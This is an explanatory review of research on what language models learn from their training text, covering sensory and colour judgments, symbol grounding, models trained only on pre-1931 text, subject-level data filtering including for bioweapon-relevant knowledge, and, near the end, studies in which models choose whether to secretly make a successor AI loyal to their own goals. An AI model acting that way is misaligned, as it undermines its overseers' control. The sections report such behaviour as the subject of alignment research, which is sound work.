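Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, also found reason to doubt that pictures explained GPT-4's improvement over older models. They had GPT models judge how similar pairs of colours, musical notes, tastes and other sensations were. The correlation between GPT-4's judgments and people's was higher than the older models' average by 0.15 for colours and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which pictures should hardly help with. The researchers attributed the improvement to better training on text.

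*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that larger models' ratings of sensory words were closer to people's, but every model tested differed from people more than people differed from one another. GPT-4 did better than the newer GPT-4o.

Low scores may reflect how a model uses a rating scale as well as what it has learned. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. They then tested it on 1,572 other words, using a measure much like the third one above. The correlation between its ratings and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Before fine-tuning, the model rated "shouter" nearly the same for every sense and action. Afterwards, its ratings had clear peaks for hearing and for the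 mouth.

The model can't have learned about unrated words from a few thousand ratings alone, so it must have combined the ratings with something it already had. When the training ratings were in Dutch and covered only the senses, the model still improved on English words, and even on actions (from 0.105 to 0.345). But fine-tuning it with questions and answers hardly helped it give ratings, so it seems to have had much of the information without being able to use it in every task. GPT-4o-mini also accepts pictures, so part of that information may not have come from text.

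However, models differed consistently from people on a less structured task. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, for which people often mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' lists differed from people's even though a search inside Google's Gemma models found features related to sensation, inner states and social life. So a model that closely matches people's ratings of abstract qualities, such as how good or exciting something is, may not bring up the same things as a person unprompted.

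### Colour similarity from text

Colour is a convenient second test because scientists have measured how different one colour looks from another to people. In the CIELAB colour space, each colour has three coordinates (lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow), and the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, took the 18 most common colour words from a survey in which 51 people each named 330 colour samples. They put the words into simple sentences, such as one saying that a skirt is red, and ran the sentences through three language models trained on text. They then compared the models' representations with CIELAB in two ways.

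The first test checked whether the word pairs most similar in a model also named the things that look most alike. The best correlation for a model called BERT was 0.24, where 1 is perfect, which is weak but very unlikely to be chance. Simple counts of neighbouring words reached 0.17.

In the second, they trained a probe to predict a colour's three coordinates from the representations, and a control probe on shuffled colours. The probe explained a larger share of the variation than the control did, by 0.76 for BERT and by up to 0.72 for the word counts. These scores are so much better because a probe can use the few numbers that carry colour and ignore the rest. Between 30 and 40 of the numbers in a representation explained nearly as much as all of them. As with the months, patterns in which words occur together already contained much of the information.

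Marjieh and colleagues got a far higher figure, a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's judgments of colour similarity and people's. But they described the colours by their web colour codes. The code #FF0000 means full red light with no green or blue, so a model could estimate similarity by comparing the numbers. The human colour judgments also came from an old, published dataset that might have been in the model's training data. The pitch result, 0.92, is less open to this second objection because the researchers had only recently collected the human judgments.

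The results of their naming test are harder to explain by arithmetic. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). Given the same codes in Russian, GPT-4 divided the blues between the two words, though not quite where Russian speakers did. *Goluboy* was its most frequent choice for 33 of 330 colours, compared with 26 for Russian speakers. In English it overused "turquoise", its most frequent choice for 46 colours, compared with 15 for English speakers.

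More recent work suggests that models' representations of colour reflect the structure of colour language more than that of colour vision. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested five text-only models and one that also takes images, using colour descriptions that people had written in up to ten languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the representations' agreement with CIELAB, a colour space based on human vision, ranged from about 0 to 0.2, while agreement between languages ranged from 0.15 to 0.7. Agreement with CIELAB peaked in the early and middle layers and fell towards the last ones, where a model prepares its next word.

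Some descriptions made the test very hard. One French contributor had named a colour "petite amie" (girlfriend), and a sighted person could not work out the colour from that either. With standard colour samples, agreement was higher and lasted through more layers.

### Colour knowledge in people born blind

People blind from birth also learn about colour. According to the *Consensus Paper*, many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle.

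A sceptic could call this a list of memorised facts. Marina Bedny, one of the researchers behind Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, traces this view to the philosopher John Locke. On this view, a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour. The experiments tested understanding by asking participants to make inferences. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They could also make such inferences about invented objects if they knew what kind of thing each object was. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that their answers closely resembled those of sighted people.

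So they had learned more than which colour goes with which noun, and they seem to have had a rough theory of why things have the colours they do. A stop sign needs a particular colour to do its job, whereas a mug can be any colour. *Latent Taxonomies* tested language models for the same kind of inference.

Blind people's knowledge of how things look has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes earlier work in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them. People may make little use of a fact in their thinking even if they can state it when asked.

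Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age, like sighted people, judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly. Perhaps people learn part of this association from language, and sight strengthens it.

These results show that a person can understand colour without seeing it. They are often also used to argue that text is enough for a machine, but a blind person has a body, has burned a finger on something that others call red-hot, and can ask questions. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants gestured less than sighted ones for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but just as much for objects that people do handle. Someone who has peeled a banana can mime peeling it. A text-only model has never handled anything, and its ratings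 are weakest for this kind of knowledge.

### Whether words need contact with the world

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each unknown word is defined by more unknown words. In his view, at least some words must connect to things through the senses. Trott points out in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that language models are close to a textbook case of the problem, since they define each word by the words that occur around it.

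In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, as *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains. They argued that a text contains the expressions but not the intentions, so a model that has only text lacks one side of the relation.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out three replies. One comes from Piantadosi and Hill (2022), who hold in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People learn concepts such as justice, prime numbers and quarks, which nobody has touched, mostly through relations that text can convey. This view has something in common with Davidson's idea that a belief about trees depends on many other beliefs about trees.

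Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply differently in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, arguing that a person can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because other people have used the name for him and passed it on. A model trained on what those people wrote may connect the name to him in the same way. Ellie Pavlick, who also worked on the 2021 colour study, treats this as a question to investigate through experiments on what models' representations contain. In a 2022 survey, about half of the researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

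The experiments bear most directly on how much information about the senses text contains. It contains at least some, since even counts of neighbouring words carry part of the structure of colour. The results also support Piantadosi and Hill's view when it comes to how good, exciting or concrete things are. They support it less for bodily action, but a defender can reply that the relations are in the text and these models failed to extract them. The large gains from fine-tuning give that reply some support.

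Harnad's followers can object that the relations between colours don't establish which colour is which. Rotating the whole colour circle by a quarter turn would leave the distances between colours unchanged, so a test that compares only distances would give the same score. In practice colours are less evenly arranged, which would help to identify them. The probes in the 2021 study avoided the problem because the researchers supplied the colours' true coordinates, and so made the connection to the world themselves.

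None of these tests can settle Bender and Koller's argument. A model could match people's ratings on every sense and action, and by their definition its words would still have no meaning unless they were connected to somebody's intention to communicate. Mandelkern and Linzen dispute that kind of conclusion on philosophical grounds. If we define a concept by abilities, though, the practical question is which abilities text can support. So far, the answer differs between the value people place on things, the colours they see and the way they use their bodies.

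## Language models that know nothing after 1930

What a text-only model learns about people depends on the age of its text as well as the amount. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented talkie-1930, a language model with 13 billion parameters trained only on English text published before 1931. Its training data came to 260 billion *tokens* (words and fragments of words) from books, newspapers, magazines, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The makers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

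Unlike most of the other limited datasets, this one is full of people. They marry, go to court, fall ill and write letters home.

### A twin trained on the modern web

Talkie's makers also trained a matched control, which they call its modern twin. The twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computing, but on FineWeb, a collection of recent web pages. Talkie is small by current standards, so comparing it with a leading chatbot would mostly show the effect of size. If talkie fails a question that its twin answers, the difference most likely comes from the training text.

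The two collections differ in text quality as well as date. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so the makers relied on software that reads scanned pages, and it makes many mistakes. In their experiments, models trained on the software's output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests overall, though about as well on understanding language and handling numbers. The gap roughly halved when the makers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Bad scans and a different mix of subjects probably explain some of the remaining gap, so it doesn't measure what people in 1930 didn't know.

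### Surprise at later events

Researchers can look for other gaps by measuring how unexpected a sentence is to a language model. The usual measure of *surprise* is −log₂ P / n, where P is the probability the model gives the text and n is the text's length in bytes (roughly one byte per English character). A score of 1 means that the model gave each character a probability of one half, on average, and a score of 2 means one quarter.

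Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal (how improbable the model rates a text) on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", and averaged it by the decade of the event. Average surprisal rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise for descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Talkie's surprisal averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. That difference makes a 100-character description roughly 100 trillion times less probable under the model.

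Descriptions of recent events might be harder for any model to predict, so a rise in surprise means little without a control. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, traces this precaution to earlier work by Lazaridou and colleagues. Luo and colleagues used a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, as their control, and its surprise stayed fairly flat across the centuries. The rise in Talkie's surprise therefore probably comes from its cutoff. The measure still can't separate unfamiliar events from unfamiliar words, since a model trained on text without the word "laser" will assign a low probability to any sentence about lasers.

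Surprise began to rise slightly before the cutoff, probably because people keep writing about an event for decades and talkie's data contains only the first year or two of writing about 1929.

### Python from a few examples

Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so talkie's training text should contain no Python programs. Its makers used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to test whether it could learn from examples in the prompt. They supplied a few randomly chosen Python functions, let the model try each problem 100 times, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked. They ran the test on pairs of models trained with increasing amounts of computing, one model in each pair on old text and the other on web text.

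The models trained on old text scored far lower than their counterparts, whose data included code, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

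Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but a model that copies an example with small random changes could also produce the minus sign within 100 attempts. The improvement with scale is stronger evidence, though larger models may simply copy more accurately.

### Steamships in 2026

Talkie has also answered questions about the present, but these answers are anecdotes from single conversations. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie described a Europe of 2026 with a billion inhabitants, iron railways across the continent, and steamships that take ten days between London and New York. The fastest liners of 1930 took about half that time, so part of this description was already out of date at talkie's cutoff.

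Talkie also answered that a second world war was unlikely, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It then named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible sources of conflict. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, but one good guess among several is very weak evidence that the model can forecast. Highload's Ukrainian article *Вінтажний чат-бот* reports that talkie correctly described the Nazis as an antisemitic party but gave their leader's name as Hermann Josef von Hitler, born in 1870.

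When talkie lacks a concept, it may produce a made-up answer instead of an admission of ignorance. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, asked it for an SVG (a modern picture format) of a pelican riding a bicycle. The reply was that somebody had generated one in 1860, and that pelicans sometimes fish on horseback on the banks of the Rhine.

In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes talkie as a model floating in time. The slow steamships fit this description. The training text covers a long period, and pretraining doesn't teach the model to answer as if it were the last year covered.

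### How later facts got in

Some information from after 1930 still reached talkie, although a date limit looks easier to enforce than the removal of a subject because most publications carry a date. When someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his laws, but it dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. They say the larger model also has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

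Modern facts can enter the training data when a catalogue misdates a document or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnote. To find them, the makers built a classifier that checks *n-grams* (runs of a few consecutive words) for signs that a document is too recent. A phrase such as "the United Nations" would be an obvious sign, but one modern footnote in a long book is easy to miss. The makers also avoided the most accurate software for reading scans, because it uses modern AI models that sometimes insert modern facts.

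Luo and colleagues found another way that later text had entered the training data of TypewriterLM, their own model with a cutoff of 1913. The model could produce the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The likely source was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Library records may give only the first year of a series, so later volumes passed the date filter. An earlier version of the model had apparently learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

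To measure leakage, researchers asked several historical models about 1,744 events. A modern AI model then checked whether each answer contained correct information that was not in the question.

| Model (chat version) | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
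| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Talkie's 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025. Actual leakage may be higher, since a leaked fact shows up only if the model can reproduce it. The smallest models may show little leakage mainly because they can reproduce almost nothing from their training data.

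Luo and colleagues also warn that modern social values may have leaked into TypewriterLM without their tests detecting it. The same could be true of talkie. Such leaks are hard to detect because an opinion about working wives, unlike an election, has no date that a researcher can check.

### Modern models as teachers

Modern influence had a second way in when the makers turned talkie into a chatbot:

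1. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers built from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and similar works.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, judged talkie's answers to a wide range of prompts, and further training made answers of the preferred kind more likely. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They fine-tuned talkie again on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

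In the second step, Claude Sonnet supplied only preferences, but these reflect modern ideas of a good answer. After this step, an earlier version of talkie answered in the style of list-based web articles. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that such training makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and hope to use models trained on old text as judges in future.

This matters for any question about talkie's view of people. If the chatbot says something generous about women or foreigners, the remark may come from a book from 1925 or from Claude's preferences. The base model, which has been through none of these steps, is a safer source, but it is harder to question because it only continues text.

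Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's training answers. Every word of an answer had to come from an old source passage, apart from a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". The better of two versions won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, whose training included answers that modern models wrote freely. TypewriterLM has about twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, so the restriction may have made it less capable.

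### People as writers described them before 1931

Talkie predicts everyday behaviour fairly well. It scored 49.8% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks which of four endings best continues a description of an ordinary activity. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model trained on web text, scored 48.8%, and the modern Qwen3-4B scored 65.9%.

Wording accounts for part of such differences. Luo and colleagues selected questions about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite 2,048 of them in the style of around 1800. GPT-2 XL's score fell from 48.2% on the selected questions to 41.2% on the rewritten ones, while Talkie's rose slightly, from 51.2% to 52.3%. A model can evidently seem not to know what people do because the test uses unfamiliar wording.

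*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer as writers of a particular time and place would. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some questions describe a fictional character and ask what that character might say. The answer can depend, for example, on how young people spoke to their parents.

In one version of the test, the researchers checked whether a model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. On questions that called for a passage or a line of dialogue, talkie's base model did so 24.9% of the time and its twin 13.6%. On knowledge and reasoning questions, the scores were 44.0% and 34.1%. Style may explain much of talkie's lead on passages and dialogue, since it gives old-fashioned wording a higher probability regardless of content.

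Talkie lost its lead when the models had to write their own answers to the same kind of writing task. Its chat version scored 32.9 out of 100, compared with 71.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Talkie's style also matched a date about 13 years later than the one requested, on average, compared with about four years later for GPT-6 Astra.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had tentatively concluded that models might need pretraining on period prose to simulate historical views reliably. *Chronologic*, which all three also worked on, suggests that wide knowledge and the ability to reason may help more. But the leading models still exaggerate. They use "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have said them, and can make female characters too pious.

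The most direct evidence on sex and race comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which assigned 121 people to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants predicted how their model would complete statements, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. They also asked their own questions, and those assigned to talkie often asked whether women were equal to men, whether all races were equal and whether homosexuality was permitted. They often challenged talkie because its answers supported equality in the abstract but not in judgments about particular groups.

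The conversations lowered participants' opinion of the past. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how much people a century ago had valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 after talking to talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 after talking to GPT-5.5. The larger drop shows that talkie's answers influenced participants' ratings, but it doesn't measure the answers themselves. The two models also differed in size and style, and participants knew which one came from the past. Yakura and colleagues suggest using talkie's twin as a closer control.

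If the participants were right about the inconsistency, talkie falls short on the last of the five abilities that make up the concept of a human being, which is counting all people as people. Many writers before 1931 praised equality and denied it to most of the world, so a model with the same inconsistency may have learned its data well. Yakura and colleagues point out that literate and well-connected people are overrepresented in the surviving text, so talkie's answers are not a reliable guide to the opinions of people in 1930.

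There seems to be no comparable test of how talkie describes illness or childhood. Its data ends before doctors could prescribe antibiotics, so it probably describes some infections as deadly even though they are now easy to cure.

### Other dates and other languages

A series of models with different cutoff dates would make it easier to isolate the effect of the date. Researchers at the universities of Zurich and Cologne have trained such a series, called Ranke-4B. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the Ranke models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens of text. The cutoffs are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to a summary on daily.dev, which adds that the team plans special access rules for sensitive historical content. In Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, the Zurich researchers say that they and colleagues in Mannheim want to use such models to reconstruct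 what people in the past believed.

The data for 1929 and 1933 presumably comes from similar publications and scans. If the two models described the unemployed differently, the four years between them would therefore be a more likely explanation than any single cause would be for a difference between talkie and its twin.

Newer projects use other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* does similar work with classical Chinese. Talkie's training text describes Poles and Chinese people mostly as writers in English saw them. Comparing Talkie with these models could show how much of its picture of people comes from the language and how much from the period.

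Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. In September their page still described the model as a plan, and they do not seem to have released it since. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to get worse as historical models grow, and a model with better recall would also reveal more of what the filters had missed.

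## Language models with one subject removed

Researchers have also trained language models on modern text with a single subject left out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove language models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology. They were interested in safety, since a developer may want a model that helps with biology research but can't help anyone make a biological weapon. They used medicine as a stand-in because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities.

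Medicine contains much of what people know about human bodies. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, diseases, neurology and human physiology. It did not include casual mentions of anatomy, so the training text could still describe somebody rubbing his cold hands.

### Filtering by document and by token

The usual method is to have a classifier score each document and discard the ones about medicine. But medical facts also turn up in documents about other subjects. For example, one article in the researchers' data praised a way of growing vegetables in water and mentioned *E. coli*. A document filter has to either discard the whole article or keep it all.

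Keeping a document that is only partly about the removed subject is risky, because models can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. But discarding the whole document wastes harmless text. If 50 tokens in a 1,000-token article are medical, a document filter also removes the other 950.

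Token filtering removes only the 50:

1. A classifier judges whether each token belongs to a medical passage. It uses the words on both sides, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.
2. In *loss masking*, the medical tokens stay in the text, but training does not adjust the model to predict them. The model can still use them as context for other words.
3. In *removal*, the program also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never receives it.

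The researchers tested token filtering and document filtering on models with 521 million parameters, varying the strictness so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Among models that were equally poor at predicting medical papers, those trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than those trained with document filtering.

A token filter needs a classifier that can judge single words, and even the best one in the study disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When the researchers added more errors at random, filtering became much less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but it also removed more harmless text and made the models worse at everything.

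### What the models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering had a greater effect on the larger ones. They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train it with token removal, and about one thirtieth with document filtering.

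The first figure is probably rough. Under the usual recipe, computing grows with the square of model size, so the smallest model in the series would have used about 1/900 as much as the largest. The researchers therefore seem to have extended their trend line beyond the models they trained.

On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their scores on other sciences and on non-scientific subjects stayed about the same, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Some loss in biology was likely, because the definition of medicine included immunology and virology, which are also part of biology.

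The models trained with token filtering often answered common health questions with fluent nonsense. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. According to the paper's text, an AI judge rated these models' answers about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's, but a figure caption gives the ratio as little as a twentieth.

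These models still gave answers in the form of medical answers, but with most of the content missing. The tests don't show how much ordinary knowledge of people the models also lost. A model could fail every exam question about fractures and still predict that a man who has fallen off a ladder will want help, because novels and news reports describe such falls without discussing medicine.

### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

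A model that has learned nothing about a subject might be hard to control when a user brings it up. To test this, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tried new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

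The researchers suggest that refusing questions about a whole missing subject is easy because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Their probes support this. In the filtered models, a probe could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as in the unfiltered ones, but it had trouble distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Of the abilities that make up a concept, recognizing medicine as a distinct kind of thing had survived much better than separating its branches.

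Such a model could refuse all medical questions, but it would be hard to train it to answer questions about headaches and refuse ones about infections.

### Withholding dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, leaving out documents on biological topics that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons.

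Their filter had two stages. A program first passed every document that contained fewer than two words from a list of technical terms. This cleared about 92% of the documents with almost no computation. A classifier then judged the rest by their content. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list had caught. The filtered models trained on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one, with a little data repeated to replace what was removed, so the unfiltered model is a good matched control.

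The result was hard to test because a model can beat random guessing on the standard test of this knowledge without having it. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they had the model score each answer separately so that it could not compare them.

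| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Target subject, options shown | Target subject, options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

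The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the second test. They stayed above chance on the first, perhaps because some answers could still be inferred from the questions. General ability hardly changed. The apparent gains in the last two rows come largely from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

The filtered models could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. They did well on 1,000 questions that the researchers wrote from the abstracts of biology papers, as long as the prompt included the relevant abstract. They had evidently learned enough general biology and English to understand a passage on the withheld subject, and mainly lacked the facts. This makes the filter a weaker safeguard for any model that can search the web. But a company that controls access to its model could benefit by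 supplying the facts to the model only for trusted users.

Further training can also restore withheld knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training, but the protection was not permanent.

The same methods could remove knowledge that a government dislikes. *Position (2026)*, a paper about the use of safety research for censorship, argues that word lists work well for removing particular facts or events, while classifiers can remove more abstract concepts and viewpoints. If so, a developer removing the concept of a human being would need a classifier, because nearly every document depends on that concept, almost always without naming it.

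### Toxic text and polite models

Filtering has a less straightforward effect on how models behave. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data.

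Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has more things to represent than it has numbers to represent them with, so the directions that stand for different things have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of feature i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. E is therefore the feature's highest cosine similarity to any other, ignoring minus signs. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a feature that seldom occurred in the data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the feature became more common.

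This matters for *steering*, a technique that shifts a model's internal numbers along a chosen direction while it writes. If the direction for insults overlaps with the one for football, steering the model away from insults will also affect what it writes about football. A model trained on more insults might represent them more separately from other topics, which would make them easier to suppress.

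The experiments mostly support this. Without steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was more abusive than the clean model, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a 100-point toxicity scale. The prompts came from a test that includes attacks on ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people. With weak steering, the 4chan model's score fell to 16.3, while the clean model's fell only to 36.3, and both remained about equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering lowered the scores to 2.6 and 19.8, but it damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the clean model's. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made the steered models worse again.

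The evidence that the model represents toxicity better is weaker. Probes on the model with the most 4chan text were only about one percentage point more accurate on average, though the best probes improved more. Li and colleagues also kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with 4chan text had more data in total. A control model trained with the same amount of extra clean text instead would have shown whether the abusive content itself helped.

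Even so, the steering results show that a model can have a concept without acting well. The 4chan model was better equipped to recognise insults to disabled people, but without steering it produced more of them. That ability became useful once somebody steered the model away from such insults.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reconcile these results with their own. They suggest that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and appears in few documents, such as a fact about a virus. A tendency to be abusive is harder to filter out because it needs no precise knowledge, and a model can put it together from ordinary words. On this hypothesis, good conduct may also require some acquaintance with bad conduct. The hypothesis fits the studies so far, but they used different models, filters and tests, and nobody has compared removing knowledge with removing a tendency while keeping everything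 else the same.

### Stories about misbehaving AI

A model also learns from its training data how AI systems are expected to behave, and much of the text about AI describes machines that deceive or attack people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such stories influence a model's behaviour. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The first trained on ordinary text. The second trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with evil non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The third trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and the fourth on ordinary text plus about 1% in which they behaved well.

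The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set.

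| Training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The good examples often described an AI that weighed the harmful action and decided against it. The filtered model was trained on hardly any text about such decisions. Combining the filter with the good examples worked about as well as the good examples alone.

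Random choice would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for the good action, and adding stories of bad AI barely changed this. Adding stories of good AI produced a clear preference, which extended to questions the stories had not covered. All the models then received the same further training in helpful and safe behaviour. With a prompt that encouraged such behaviour, the ordinary model chose the bad action on 34% of the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model given stories of bad AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away, much as Li and colleagues found with abuse.

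These results show what a model chooses in written scenarios. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for realistic tests in which an AI uses tools over many steps, and they had the resources for only one training run of each kind. Training on the good examples also lowered scores on general tests by two to four percentage points.

Two later studies filtered the smaller datasets used in fine-tuning, with different results. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough (2026)* used records of AI agents at work, which another model had generated under instructions to behave badly. Deleting the harmful actions from the records did not remove the bad tendency from models trained on them. Traces of it apparently remained in the other steps, perhaps in the agent's wording or the order in which it used its tools. *Alignment Forecasting (2026)* reports more success with a filter that predicts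 how a dataset will change a model's behaviour and removes text accordingly. On ordinary chat data, this filter led to the least added misbehaviour in all four models tested, tying with a simpler classifier on one of them. That result comes from a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't contradict the finding about agents.

### Large models and poor data

Every filter described so far discards some useful text along with its target. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that this loss matters more as models grow. They compared a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. The filters removed pages such as those that were repetitive, in other languages or seemed low in quality. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample.

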